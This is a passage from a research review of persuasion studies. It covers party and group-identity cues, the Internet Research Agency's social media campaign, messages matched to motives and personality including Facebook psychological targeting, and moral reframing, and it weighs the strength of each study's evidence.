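- A group cue reports what the group thinks or does, such as "95% of House Democrats support this bill". It needs no argument.
- A message from a fellow member gives an argument and attributes it to someone in the group.
- A threat to the group's standing warns members that the group is about to lose an election, say, or that outsiders despise it.

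Self-categorisation theory applies most directly to cues about the group's position, which should shift members' opinions towards it. An argument from a fellow member may instead be read more closely. In a 1990 study, Mackie, Worth and Asuncion gave students a message on a relevant issue. Strong arguments persuaded them more than weak ones when the message came from a student at their own university, but neither kind persuaded them when it came from outside. A threat to the group gives members no position to adopt, but social identity theory predicts that it will make them angry and want to defend the group. This may lead to action without changing anyone's opinion. Moral reframing differs from all three because it appeals to values common in a group and needn't mention the group.

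### Group norms in everyday behaviour

Deborah Terry and Michael Hogg published the best-known early support for the theory in 1996. They followed students in two studies, one on exercise and one on sun protection. According to Smith and Louis, students who thought their friends and peers at university favoured the behaviour had stronger intentions to do it, and this link was stronger among those who identified strongly with these peers. Among the other students, personal factors predicted intentions best. Terry, Hogg and White (1999), in *The Theory of Planned Behaviour*, examined the same question for household recycling with 143 residents aged 17 to 59. Other researchers have reported the same pattern as in the student studies for smoking, binge drinking and healthy eating.

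None of these studies experimentally varied norms. A student who intends to exercise may assume that her friends do too, especially if she feels close to them, or she may have chosen friends who exercise. Either would produce the pattern that Terry and Hogg found, even if the group had influenced no one.

Later researchers manipulated the norm. They usually measure people's attitude to an issue and their identification with a group, then show them bar charts of the group's opinion. Some participants see charts in which the group agrees with them, and others see charts in which it disagrees. The experimenters then ask whether people will sign a petition or give time to the cause. Smith and Louis report that across a range of issues, people acted on their attitudes more when the group agreed with them than when it disagreed.

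It is less certain whether identification strengthens the effect. *Group norms, attitude accessibility, and mode of behavioural decision-making* (Smith and Terry, 2003) reports two experiments, the first with 211 people. Norms mattered whether people decided quickly or carefully, but they mattered more to strong identifiers only when conditions favoured careful thought. Smith and Louis suggest that committed members want to weigh the group's norm and need time to do it. That is possible, but the result depends on whether the gap between strong and weak identifiers differed between conditions, and a sample of this size would usually miss or exaggerate such a difference.

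In studies of messages about eating vegetables and limiting junk food, Liu also found that the effect of a norm depended on how central the group was to the recipient. The messages just reported what other group members ate, so this finding is closer to what a health agency would want to know.

Smith and Louis describe two further experiments, in which Joanne Smith and her colleagues told some participants that they would have to justify their decisions in a discussion with fellow group members, and told others to expect a discussion of something else. People who cared little about the group followed its norm more when they expected to justify their decisions, while people who cared a lot followed it more when they did not expect to. Strong identifiers may therefore be the better audience for a leaflet that people read alone, but weak identifiers may conform just as much in a meeting or when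 making a public pledge.

Researchers can also remind some people of their group membership and not others. In a 1998 experiment by Wellen, Hogg and Terry, students who learned that fellow students shared their attitude picked up more litter in a courtyard, but only when the experimenters had first reminded them that they were students. This supports the theory's causal claim, though only for a temporary state of mind.

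### Party positions against policy content

Cohen's experiments produced some of the largest effects in this literature. In the first, he gave 48 liberal and 31 conservative students an invented newspaper report about a welfare policy. One version of the policy was more generous than any real American programme, paying a family with one child almost $800 a month and providing many other benefits. The other paid $250 a month and stopped after a year and a half. The report also said either that 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans supported the policy, or the reverse, and quoted a politician from each side.

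These are the average ratings, from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour):

| Party in favour | Policy | Liberal students | Conservative students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Generous | 5.22 | 2.38 |
| Democrats | Stringent | 5.70 | 3.00 |
| Republicans | Generous | 3.75 | 6.13 |
| Republicans | Stringent | 2.55 | 4.86 |

In Cohen's study, liberals supported even a harsh policy if Democrats did, and conservatives supported even a lavish one if Republicans did. Changing which party was in favour shifted each group's support by more than two standard deviations, compared with an average of 0.29 for fear appeals. Part of this gap arises because Cohen compared a policy that participants' own party supported with one that it opposed, and included no neutral version.

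A second experiment, with 54 liberals, added a neutral version that did not mention parties. Participants who read it preferred the generous policy (4.75 against 3.31). When Republicans backed the generous policy and Democrats backed the stringent one, the preference reversed (3.20 against 5.00). Students who rated themselves knowledgeable about welfare reacted the same way as the rest. The quotations from politicians could have contributed to the effect, since they were arguments from fellow members as well as cues to the party's position. Cohen therefore gave only the percentages in a follow-up with 29 liberals. Learning that Democrats opposed the generous policy still lowered its rating, from 5.20 to 4.07.

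The effect extended to something like political action. Cohen gave 49 liberals a report on a job-training scheme and asked them to write an editorial that they believed would inform policy makers. Of those who read nothing about parties, 76% wrote in favour of the scheme, while 71% of those who learned that Democrats opposed it wrote against it. The second group recalled as many details as the first, so they had not simply stopped reading, but they listed more thoughts about the scheme's harsh features and rated it as more conservative. In all these experiments, students said that the details of the policy and their own philosophy had shaped their view much more than the parties' positions had.

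Cohen didn't test whether strong identifiers follow their party more than weak ones do. He recruited students who had placed themselves near the ends of the scales for party and ideology and who held strong views on welfare, so he had no weak partisans to compare them with. Within his samples, the more extreme students did not follow their party more than the others did, but the samples were small and the range of views was narrow.

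The students also used what they had read about the policy, as well as who supported it. On average, the policy's content had no direct effect in the first experiment, as Cohen reported. But when Republicans were in favour, liberals rated the generous policy 1.2 points above the stringent one, and when Democrats were in favour, conservatives preferred the stringent policy by about 0.6 points. These differences were reversed when a student's own party was in favour. Cohen suggested several explanations, one being that people trust a party more when it takes an unexpected position.

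### Republicans who followed Trump in both directions

*Does Party Trump Ideology?* (Barber and Pope, 2019) compared strong partisans with weaker ones. Before and during his first presidential campaign, Donald Trump had made both liberal and conservative statements on several issues. For instance, he had spoken both for and against a higher minimum wage. Barber and Pope could therefore truthfully tell some people that Trump held the liberal position and others that he held the conservative one, then ask for their own view.

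Comparing responses to Trump's conservative and liberal positions separates loyalty from ideology. A committed conservative might well agree with his conservative positions on principle, so a shift to the right would be little evidence of loyalty. Conservative principles don't easily explain a shift to the left on hearing that Trump holds the liberal position. Barber and Pope found that strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, self-described conservatives and people who knew little about politics were the most likely to follow him in either direction.

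This is better evidence for the differential effect than Cohen's, because people with weaker attachments saw the same cues. People who called themselves conservative were among the readiest to accept a liberal policy from their leader, which suggests that for many of them the label refers to a group more than a set of beliefs.

The design has two limits for this question. Strong Republicans differ from weak ones in age, news habits and much else. Trump was also an unusually dominant leader who had just taken over his party, so his cue may be a poor guide to what a party committee or a local candidate can achieve.

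### What a party cue tells people

Voters may follow their party because its position is informative, rather than out of loyalty. Few have time to study a welfare bill, and a Democrat who has agreed with Democratic legislators in the past can reasonably guess that a bill they almost all support is better than it looks. If this explanation is right, strong partisans follow the party more because they have more reason to trust it, and we would expect them to still respond to other information, including arguments against the party's position.

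Barber and Pope's finding about political knowledge fits this account, since people who know little about politics have the most to learn from a cue. Their finding about strong Republicans fits less well, because strong partisans generally know more about politics than weak ones. If people followed Trump only to make up for what they didn't know, strong Republicans should have followed him less than weak Republicans did.

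A 2009 experiment by Adam Berinsky, with 4,019 American adults, found that party cues affected support for a military intervention in South Korea more than information about the policy did, though both clearly mattered. Changing the parties' positions from united opposition to united support raised public support by 12 to 22%. Changing the reasons for the intervention and the likely casualties moved it by 5 to 12%.

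More recently, Ryan McKay and a colleague at Royal Holloway, University of London, tested what makes people rely less on party cues. According to the NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026), clear information about a policy made people less likely to let party cues decide their opinion, but encouraging them to think harder about politics did not measurably help. If people followed their party out of laziness, that encouragement should have made some difference. The pattern fits better with people using party cues when they lack information about a policy, and relying on them less once they have more. Again, the result concerns people in general and doesn't separate devoted partisans from casual ones.

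The main test of the rival reading is an experiment by Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*. Suppose an argument raises Republicans' support for a policy from 50% to 56%, while learning that Trump opposes the policy, without hearing the argument, lowers support from 50% to 40%. If loyalty closes people's minds, the argument should have no effect on Republicans who know Trump's position, and their support should stay near 40%. If they treat the argument and the cue as separate pieces of information, the argument should still add 6 points, bringing support to about 46%. A pollster who compared only that 46% with the original 50% might wrongly conclude that the argument had failed.

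Tappin and his colleagues tested 48 persuasive messages on 24 real policy issues, collecting 22,499 responses from 4,531 Americans. They sometimes told partisans that their own leader, Trump or Joe Biden, disagreed with the message. These cues moved opinion, often by more than the arguments did. But the arguments worked about as well with an opposing cue as without one, across issues and demographic groups. Adding the separate effects of the cue and the argument, which gives 46% in the invented example, predicted the results closely.

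Cohen had claimed the opposite. One version of his job-training report contained scientific evidence, which students rated as equally strong whether or not they knew of Democratic opposition, and he concluded that they had discounted strong arguments that contradicted their group. But the version with this evidence was no more persuasive than the vaguer one even among students who had read nothing about the parties, so his experiment couldn't test whether a party cue blocks the effect of stronger arguments. The experiment by Tappin and his colleagues is also far larger and covers many more issues, so it deserves much more weight on this point.

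Their result rules out a large loss of receptiveness to arguments among American partisans on ordinary policy questions once their leader has taken a position. Loyalty may still play a part, because a leader's cue could work entirely through identity and leave the effect of an argument intact. A campaign that wants to persuade the other side's voters against their leader's position starts with less support among them, but its arguments still shift their views.

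### Threats to the party's standing

In *Expressive Partisanship*, Huddy, Mason and Aarøe (2015) asked what makes partisans care who wins. Political scientists disagree over whether people support a party mainly because it will enact policies they want (the instrumental view) or because it is part of who they are (the expressive view). Across four studies, Huddy and her colleagues measured partisan identity with a scale of several questions. Scores on this scale accounted for people's campaign activity better than strong opinions on important issues did.

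*Expressive Partisanship* also tested how partisans reacted to messages that threatened an electoral defeat or promised a victory. As noted earlier, strong partisans became angrier than weak ones at the prospect of losing. They also became more positive at the prospect of winning. Two comparisons make the result more convincing. People with strong and ideologically consistent views on issues did not react more than others to these messages, so the result isn't simply due to people who care about politics being excitable. And messages about the party's victory or defeat aroused partisans more than messages about winning or losing on central policy issues.

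Huddy, Bankert and Davies (2018), in *Expressive versus instrumental partisanship in multiparty European systems*, report that partisans react to threats and reassurances in much the same way across four European democracies. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on having only two main parties. Levels of identification differ between the countries, which helps to explain why partisan behaviour is more intense in some than in others.

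Of the results on identification, these come closest to a technique that suits a particular audience, but the outcome measured is emotion. An angry partisan may knock on more doors without changing their mind about anything, and the anger may fade before election day. Fossum (2015), writing for Aarhus University, reported Aarøe's warning from the study that supporters whose attachment no longer depends on any assessment of policy may be open to empty rhetoric and may work for candidates whose views they don't share. The Republicans who followed Trump to the left suggest that this can happen, at least in survey answers.

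### The Internet Research Agency

The Internet Research Agency was a company in St Petersburg that paid people to pose as Americans on social media. Many of its accounts and pages took the name of a group, such as Blacktivist, Heart of Texas and United Muslims of America. The company bought a few thousand advertisements and published far more ordinary posts, which praised the groups, claimed to express their opinions and warned of their enemies. All three kinds of identity appeal appeared in the same feeds, from people pretending to be fellow members.

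The Internet Research Agency addressed very different audiences. The Senate Intelligence Committee found in *Russia's Use of Social Media* (2019) that the agency targeted no group of Americans more than African Americans. In May 2016 the agency used two of its pages to call a protest against an Islamic centre in Houston and a counter-protest in its defence, at the same place and time. Facebook told Congress in 2017 that as many as 126 million people might have seen the agency's Facebook content. That figure counts anyone who may have had at least one post in their feed over about two years, and does not measure whether people read the posts or believed them.

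In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter in the 2016 US election*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) came much closer to measuring who saw the posts. They surveyed nearly 1,500 American Twitter users repeatedly during the campaign and used the accounts each person followed to work out which of the agency's tweets could have appeared in their feed. Just 1% of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure. Strong Republicans had roughly nine times as many of these tweets in their feeds as Democrats and independents did. Users saw far more posts from news organisations and American politicians than from the agency.

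Eady and colleagues then compared exposure with changes in people's positions on issues, how polarised they were and how they voted, and found no meaningful relationship with any of these. An earlier study by Bail and colleagues (2020) had reached a similar result with 1,239 Twitter users in late 2017. The users who interacted with the agency's accounts mostly had strong political interests and like-minded networks, and the interactions had no detectable effect on six measures of attitudes and behaviour.

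The evidence is limited because nobody assigned the tweets at random and the results cover only one platform, while the agency was also very active on Facebook and Instagram. One per cent of 1,500 users is 15 people, so the study provides little evidence about the few who saw the most tweets. It also doesn't cover the agency's efforts among Black Americans on Instagram, or the separate Russian operation that stole and leaked Democratic emails. Still, if the tweets had greatly changed ordinary users' minds, these studies should have found some trace of it.

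### Why committed partisans have little room to move

The agency's tweets mainly reached people who already agreed with them, as we should expect when people choose which accounts to follow. These people could not agree much more than they already did, which researchers call a ceiling effect.

Suppose, for example, that 97% of strong Republicans and 45% of independents already intend to vote for the Republican candidate, and that each tweet wins over one in a thousand of the rest in either group. Showing each strong Republican nine tweets then raises the candidate's support in that group by about 0.03 percentage points (0.009 × 3%), while showing each independent one tweet raises it by about 0.055 (0.001 × 55%). The strong Republicans see nine times as many tweets, but their support rises only about half as much because so few of them are left to win over.

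In his second experiment, Cohen left out the condition in which liberals would have read that Democrats supported the generous policy. They were likely to favour it anyway, so the cue could have done little to change their views. His large effects came from cases where the party's position contradicted what students would otherwise have thought about a policy they had never heard of. Trump's liberal statements similarly left Republicans room to change their views. The Russian accounts left less room, because they mostly told conservatives to dislike people they already disliked.

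This partly reconciles the experiments with the null results from Twitter. Strong identifiers can change their opinion a great deal when their group takes a new or surprising position, but they can hardly become more loyal to a candidate they already support. Identity appeals may therefore seem to work best on weak identifiers in a study that measures only vote choice, and on strong identifiers in a study of opinion on an obscure bill.

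Some ceilings come from the questionnaire, because a strong partisan who has already given the highest answer on a seven-point scale can't report a stronger view later. Others are real, because a person has only one vote. Ceilings matter less for outcomes such as anger, donations and hours of volunteering, where even committed supporters differ widely. This is why the emotional reactions that Huddy and her colleagues measured could be large among strong partisans whose votes were never in doubt.

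Real people turned up to both Houston protests, so the agency could evidently get some Americans to act. But attendance alone doesn't show that its appeals worked better on people who identified strongly with a group. To show that, we would need to know how many people saw the announcements but stayed home, and how strongly they identified with the groups whose names the pages had borrowed.

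## Messages matched to personality, motives and moral values

According to the functional theory of attitudes, which psychologists developed in the 1950s, people hold opinions partly because those opinions serve a purpose for them, and a message should address that purpose. For example, two people at the same protest may have come for different reasons, one to stand up for a principle and the other because friends were going. To bring them back, an organiser might remind the first of the principle and tell the second who else will be there.

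Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues (2022), in *Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior*, list five functions that attitudes can serve, drawn from early theories. An attitude can help someone gain rewards and avoid harm (the utilitarian function), get on with other people (social-adjustive), express their values (value-expressive), make sense of the world (knowledge) or protect their self-esteem (ego-defensive). Someone who wants an electric car to save money on fuel may not care what the neighbours think. These theories therefore predict that different messages will work best on different people, which is when matching is useful.

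### Image and quality

Mark Snyder and Kenneth DeBono tested the theory in 1985. They used self-monitoring, the tendency to adjust one's behaviour to suit the people around one, to predict which function an attitude serves for a given person. They expected high self-monitors to care about how a product makes them look, and low self-monitors to care more about whether it is any good.

In the first experiment, students compared pairs of advertisements for whisky, cigarettes and coffee, each pair with the same picture but different slogans. The whisky pair showed a bottle standing on the plans for a house. One slogan suggested that the drinker was moving up in the world, and the other praised the taste. High self-monitors favoured the slogans about image, while low self-monitors favoured those about quality. In a second experiment, the amounts students said they would pay for the products followed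 the same pattern.

In the third study, the experimenters telephoned students and asked whether they would try a new shampoo. Some heard that the shampoo was average at cleaning hair but above average at making it look good, and others heard the reverse. High self-monitors were more willing to try the shampoo that made hair look good, while low self-monitors were more willing to try the one that cleaned well.

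The best message differed between cohorts in these experiments, as functional theory predicts. But the experiments were small, and the participants were students who spent no money of their own. The shampoo descriptions were also artificial, since each called the product mediocre in one respect. A real manufacturer would claim that its shampoo both cleans well and looks good, and the experiment didn't include that message.

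### People who enjoy thinking

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model is another account of who is persuaded by what. Elaboration means thinking carefully about the arguments in a message. People who are willing and able to do this take the central route, and are persuaded by good arguments but not by bad ones. Others take the peripheral route and rely on simple cues, such as whether the speaker is an expert or how many arguments there are.

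In a 1981 experiment, Richard Petty, John Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman told students about a proposal to require a comprehensive exam for graduation. They told some students that it might start the following year and others that it was ten years away. The quality of the arguments made more difference to students who might have to sit the exam. The source mattered more to the rest, who were persuaded more by a report from an education commission chaired by a Princeton professor than by one from a high-school class.

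Relevance in that experiment was a circumstance the researchers assigned. The corresponding trait is need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys thinking hard. In 1983 Cacioppo, Petty and Katherine Morris reported that argument strength had a larger effect on students with a high need for cognition.

Later attempts to replicate this interaction have had mixed results. Many Labs 3, a project in which about twenty laboratories repeated well-known experiments, failed to find it in 2016. Luttrell, Petty and Xu replied in 2017 that the project's procedure had been poor, and found the interaction using an improved one. Nine laboratories then repeated their experiment with 1,219 people. The laboratories also found the interaction with the improved procedure, but it was much smaller, and they couldn't confirm that the change of procedure explained the different results. Need for cognition probably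 affects how much argument quality matters, but by less than the early studies suggested.

A persuader has little reason to write separate messages for people who like thinking and people who don't. Strong arguments work at least as well as weak ones on both groups, so anyone who has strong arguments should give them to everybody. The persuader has to choose only when space is short. If a poster has room for either an argument or a famous face, the argument may suit people who like thinking and the face may suit the others.

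The model also helps explain why matching sometimes backfires. In 1998 Petty and Duane Wegener found that people could read a message more closely when it matched the function of their attitude. Close reading makes strong arguments more persuasive and weak ones less so. A weakly argued message might therefore do better with an audience it doesn't match.

### What 702 experiments found

Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues combined 702 experiments on matching messages to people's motivation. The experiments were published up to December 2018 and included 206,482 people. A message counted as matched if it fitted the recipient's goals, needs, values or similar motives. Messages matched only to age, sex or beliefs about risk did not count. Each experiment had to assign messages at random and compare the matched message with another that promoted the same thing. The analysis therefore measures a matched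 message's advantage over another persuasive message, not over no message at all.

The average effect was a correlation of r = 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.22), equivalent to a Cohen's d of about 0.40. If 40% of people agreed after the comparison message, about 58% would agree after the matched one. Earlier meta-analyses of messages matched to demographic traits or health beliefs mostly found averages below 0.10.

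The table shows results from direct comparisons between matched and other messages. The last column gives the range in which 95% of individual effects should fall.

| Outcome | Studies | Average effect (r) | Expected range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitudes | 364 | 0.21 | −0.46 to 0.73 |
| Intentions | 369 | 0.19 | −0.36 to 0.65 |
| Self-reported behaviour | 56 | 0.08 | −0.27 to 0.40 |
| Observed behaviour | 62 | 0.18 | −0.26 to 0.56 |

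Oddly, matching had more effect on observed behaviour than on self-reported behaviour. This may be because many of the self-report studies were trials on smoking, which is hard to change. The last column matters more for anyone planning a campaign. Matching helps on average, but Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues expect about one effect in ten to be −0.20 or worse, and they recommend testing matched messages before using them widely.

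Researchers measured almost all the attitudes and intentions on the day people saw the message. The analysis includes no measurements of attitudes taken more than six months later, and only one of intentions. About 64% of the studies used students.

Many of these experiments matched messages to products or temporary motives instead of comparing cohorts. Some used, for example, a social appeal for greeting cards and a practical one for air conditioners. Others induced a motive just before the message, perhaps by having people think about themselves as members of a family. Both designs count as motivational matching, but neither shows that people with different lasting traits need different messages. The average effect was 0.22 where researchers manipulated what they matched to, 0.17 where they measured each person's motives, and 0.14 where they inferred motives from membership of a group,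 such as a nationality.

The advantage of measuring people's traits over inferring them from their group wasn't statistically significant. If the advantage really is small, a campaign could often skip the questionnaire. But this comparison is between different studies, and the few studies that tried both methods tended to find that measuring worked better.

The checks for publication bias were inconclusive. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues ran 152 tests of whether features that suggest bias, such as small samples or poor randomisation, were associated with larger or smaller effects. Of the 32 significant results, 18 suggested that effects were inflated and 14 that they were too small. Published articles reported slightly larger effects than dissertations, but chance could explain the difference.

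The interactions, which come from experiments with two messages and two kinds of recipient, look less reliable. Many were only just significant, as we would expect if researchers had searched for an analysis that gave a significant result or had left nonsignificant results unpublished. The interaction studies of attitudes averaged about 190 people, and a study of that size needs an r of about 0.14 to reach significance. The average interaction for attitudes was 0.24. Very few studies in the collection had registered their plans in advance, so the true averages are probably somewhat lower than the published ones.

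### What the matched message is compared with

Suppose 52% of liberals agree to a policy after an appeal to liberal values, 50% after a neutral appeal and 42% after an appeal to conservative values. An experimenter who compares the liberal appeal with the conservative one would report that matching gains 10 points. A campaign that already has a decent neutral leaflet would gain only 2 points by switching to the liberal appeal. The other 8 points come from not sending liberals a message they dislike, which the neutral leaflet also avoids.

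The meta-analysis results fit this concern. Matched messages had an average advantage of 0.30 over messages that conflicted with the recipient's motives, 0.19 over messages unrelated to those motives, and 0.17 over generic messages that everyone received. If half of an audience agreed after a matched message, these averages imply that about 35% would agree after a generic one and 24% after a conflicting one. Of the apparent 26-point benefit over the conflicting message, 11 points would come from that message being less persuasive than a generic one.

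The averages in this calculation come from different studies, and those with conflicting messages may have dealt with more divisive topics. Experiments that include several kinds of message provide stronger evidence. In the 2025 political experiment by Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues, mismatched messages did more harm than matched ones did good. In their volunteering experiment, 689 American adults rated six motives for volunteering and then read one of seven descriptions of an organisation. The descriptions were less persuasive the more they conflicted with the reader's own motives.

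Still, generic messages did worse than matched ones on average, and so did mixed messages that combined appeals to different motives (also by 0.17). Mixed messages are the closest equivalent in the literature to an advertisement for a shampoo that both cleans well and looks good. The result suggests that real differences between people remain, although the questions about publication bias apply here too.

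Matching also helps more when the audience is more varied. In the volunteering experiment, a motive counted as dominant if a participant rated it above their own average across the six motives. Expressing one's values was dominant for 89% of participants, learning something for 85%, and escaping one's own troubles for 18%. A charity that appealed to values in every leaflet would already match nearly nine people in ten. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues advise against building a matching system in such cases, since one message that suits the majority may do almost as well for less money.

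### Facebook advertisements for extraverts and introverts

Questionnaires are impractical for an advertiser who wants to reach millions of people. In *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) instead inferred personality from Facebook Likes, the pages and topics that users mark as interesting. They used a database linking millions of people's Likes to their personality test scores to pick 10 Likes that went with high extraversion and 10 that went with low extraversion. People who liked "Making People Laugh" tended to be extraverts, while those who liked the science-fiction series "Stargate" tended to be introverts. An advertiser could then ask Facebook to show an advertisement to users with those Likes.

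In the first experiment, Matz and colleagues advertised a British beauty retailer to women. The advertisements for extraverts were loud and sociable, with slogans about dancing in front of other people, while those for introverts were quiet. Both groups were shown both kinds for seven days, and the campaign reached about 3.1 million users and recorded 390 purchases. In the second experiment, the researchers promoted a crossword app to people high or low in openness to experience, a trait that includes curiosity and a liking for new things. The advertisements for open people stressed creativity, and the others called the crossword an old favourite. The campaign reached 84,176 users and led to 500 installations.

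Women were 1.54 times as likely to buy after seeing an advertisement that matched their personality, and users were 1.31 times as likely to install the app. These ratios compare matching with mismatching. The results for each audience, calculated from the published counts, are more revealing:

| Audience | Advertisement meant for them | Advertisement meant for the opposite type |
|---|---|---|
| Introverts, purchases per 100,000 reached | 15.9 | 8.1 |
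| Extraverts, purchases per 100,000 reached | 14.4 | 11.4 |
| Low openness, installations per 1,000 reached | 9.6 | 4.1 |
| High openness, installations per 1,000 reached | 4.8 | 5.4 |

Introverts clearly bought more after seeing the quiet advertisements. Extraverts bought more after the loud ones, but the ratio of 1.26 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.96 to 1.66, so the difference could be due to chance. If the two audiences are equally large, 15.1 women per 100,000 would buy after matched advertisements, against 13.6 if everyone saw the quiet ones. This 11% gain is much smaller than the 54% gain over mismatched advertisements. It also depends entirely on the uncertain result for extraverts, because introverts would see the quiet advertisements either way.

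In the crossword experiment, showing everyone the traditional advertisement would have worked slightly better than matching, with about 7.5 installations per 1,000 against 7.2. The traditional advertisement produced at least as many installations as the other one in both audiences. Matz and colleagues acknowledge that the matching effect came mainly from people low in openness, and that the small difference among open people was not significant. Matching can therefore beat mismatching on average even when one message is best for everybody.

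Judged by clicks, the best crossword advertisement did differ between the two audiences. Open people clicked more on the creative advertisement than on the traditional one (about 1.5% against 1.1%), and less open people did the reverse. But an app developer would presumably care more about installations than clicks. For the beauty retailer, by contrast, matching affected purchases but not clicks. It is unclear why a matched advertisement would make women more likely to buy something on a shop's website but no more likely to visit it.

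In a third experiment, Matz and colleagues advertised a bubble-shooting game only to players of similar games whose Likes suggested they were introverted. They compared the company's standard text, which promised intense action, with a calmer one about winding down after a hard day. The calmer text led to more installations (0.37% against 0.32%). Since extraverts saw neither text, the experiment can't show whether the calmer one suited introverts in particular or was simply better.

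Matz and colleagues regard their results as a conservative estimate because they guessed each person's personality from a single Like. A system that used someone's whole online history could match more accurately, but this would help only if people with different personalities respond best to different advertisements. The experiments give some evidence of this for extraversion but little for openness.

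### Who saw which advertisement

Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018), in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*, objected that the design couldn't support causal conclusions. Facebook's delivery system directs each advertisement to the users in the advertiser's selected audience who seem most likely to respond, and adjusts as responses come in. Two advertisements with the same target audience can therefore reach different kinds of people.

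Suppose a fifth of the introverted women are young, and that 30 per 100,000 of the young women buy, compared with 10 per 100,000 of the others, whichever advertisement they see. If one advertisement reaches an audience that is half young, 20 per 100,000 will buy. If the other reaches a typical mix, 14 will. The first advertisement would seem 43% better, although the two are equally effective. Matz and colleagues adjusted for age in their first experiment and for age and sex in the second, but a delivery system can use many other characteristics to choose who sees each advertisement.

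Among users low in openness, 18,210 saw the matched crossword advertisement and only 8,926 saw the mismatched one. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues left the Facebook experiments out of their meta-analysis, partly because such unequal groups suggest that the assignment wasn't random and partly because the huge samples would have dominated the results. Even equal groups wouldn't show that the assignment was random. In the beauty campaign, almost exactly the same number of introverts saw each kind of advertisement, but the women who saw one kind could still have differed from those who saw the other.

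In *Reply to Eckles et al*., Matz and her colleagues agreed that delivery systems can threaten field studies, but thought this unlikely to explain their own results. A system that found better customers for one advertisement would make that advertisement do better with both audiences. Their main finding was an interaction, in which the better advertisement depended on the audience, and they had found interactions in more than one experiment.

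This reply answers the simplest version of the objection, but a system could still learn separately for each combination of advertisement and audience, and find good customers more easily for some combinations than for others. The interaction in the crossword experiment also came from only one audience, so it is weaker support than two clear reversals would be. The reply makes the results more plausible but can't replace random assignment.

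According to *The A-B Test Deception*, platforms' own tools for testing advertisements, including Facebook's, can have the same problem, because the delivery system still chooses an optimised mix of users for each advertisement. To avoid this, researchers have to control who sees which advertisement, as they can in a survey. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* reports experiments of this kind on political advertisements matched to openness, though they again compare matched with mismatched versions. Researchers have also used AI to write matched messages, as in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*.

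### Arguing from the other side's values

Moral reframing applies matching to politics by arguing for a policy from values the audience holds, even if those values aren't the usual reasons for supporting it. It draws on moral foundations theory, according to which liberals judge right and wrong mainly by care and fairness, while conservatives give more weight than liberals do to loyalty, authority and purity.

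In an experiment published in 2013, Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer had some people read that pollution was harming nature and others that it was contaminating the air, the water and people's bodies. The second message, which appealed to purity, made conservatives more favourable to environmental protection and closed most of the usual gap between them and liberals.

In 2015 they tested this on other issues, with messages aimed at liberals as well as conservatives. In one experiment, which they described in the *New York Times* that year, they gave liberals and conservatives one of two arguments for same-sex marriage. One appealed to equal rights, and the other described same-sex couples as proud and patriotic Americans who contribute to the economy and society. Conservatives supported same-sex marriage more after the patriotic argument than after the equality argument, and liberals supported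 it equally after either.

A parallel experiment tested two messages in favor of more military spending. One appealed to pride in the armed forces, and the other said that the military gives poor people a steady salary and a way out of disadvantage. Liberals supported the spending more after the message about disadvantage, while conservatives supported it equally after either one.

These results confirm that the reframed argument works better on its intended audience. They don't show that the best message differs between audiences, because the reframed argument did no worse with the other side. If the results are right, a campaign for same-sex marriage could use the patriotic argument for everyone. The same goes for the argument that military service helps the poor.

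That conclusion is uncertain because each experiment had at most a few hundred participants and could easily have missed a moderate preference among people who already agreed with the policy. Many of those people were also near the top of the scale and had little room to respond to any argument, as with the strong partisans and their votes. A larger 2025 experiment by Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues, with about 365 people in each of the liberal, moderate and conservative groups, found that appeals to the other side's values did reduce persuasion. If that holds for the arguments Feinberg and Willer used, sending the reframed version to everyone would make it less persuasive to those who don't share the values it appeals to, and a neutral argument might be safer.

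The most useful general figure for the size of the effect comes from the 2022 meta-analysis by Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues, which groups moral reframing with other techniques that match a message's content to a personal trait. The average effect for that group was 0.17, or a d of about 0.35. The group also includes matching to self-monitoring and to cultural values, so the effect of moral reframing alone could be larger or smaller.

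Other researchers have had partial success. In 2014 Martin Day and colleagues tested moral arguments on a range of issues in two studies. Arguments from their own values strengthened the existing views of conservatives in the first study and of liberals in the second. Conservatives also became more liberal on some issues after reading arguments from conservative values, but only in the second study. Liberals did not become more conservative in either study. In 2016 Christopher Wolsko and colleagues found that conservatives became more supportive of environmental protection after messages about patriotism, authority and purity. The evidence for moving conservatives is therefore stronger than the evidence for moving liberals.

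The objection about mismatched comparisons has less force here, because the mismatched argument is often the one people would otherwise use. Feinberg and Willer asked liberals to write an argument for same-sex marriage that would persuade conservatives. Only 9% appealed to conservative values, and 69% appealed to liberal ones. Among conservatives asked to persuade liberals that English should be the official language, 8% appealed to liberal values. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues expect matching to help most where an audience usually hears messages that conflict with its values, as with conservatives and climate change.

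In two experiments with 4,138 Americans in 2023, Jan Voelkel, Joseph Mernyk and Willer described a presidential candidate who justified progressive economic policies either by patriotism, family and respect for tradition or by equality and social justice. Conservatives supported the candidate more when he used the conservative values, and so, unexpectedly, did moderates. A presidential candidate can't easily give one speech to conservatives and another to liberals, so the reaction of moderates may matter more than any difference between those two groups.

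## Scam emails and the age of the recipient

Most experiments on matching record only what people say about a message soon after reading it. Studies of phishing emails, which try to trick people into clicking a link or giving away a password, can record what people do at home. Researchers send harmless imitations and count the clicks. They can vary the persuasion technique and send the emails to different groups, so a single experiment can compare how often each group clicks in response to each technique.

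In 2024, more than 147,000 Americans aged 60 and over reported losing nearly $4.9 billion online, or about $33,000 each, according to FBI figures quoted in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025). But reported losses depend on how much money people have and whether they report fraud, as well as on how easily they are deceived. According to *Spot the Scam* (2026), a study of younger and older adults, the evidence is mixed on whether older people are more susceptible to fraud or just more likely to report it.

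### Three weeks of imitation scams

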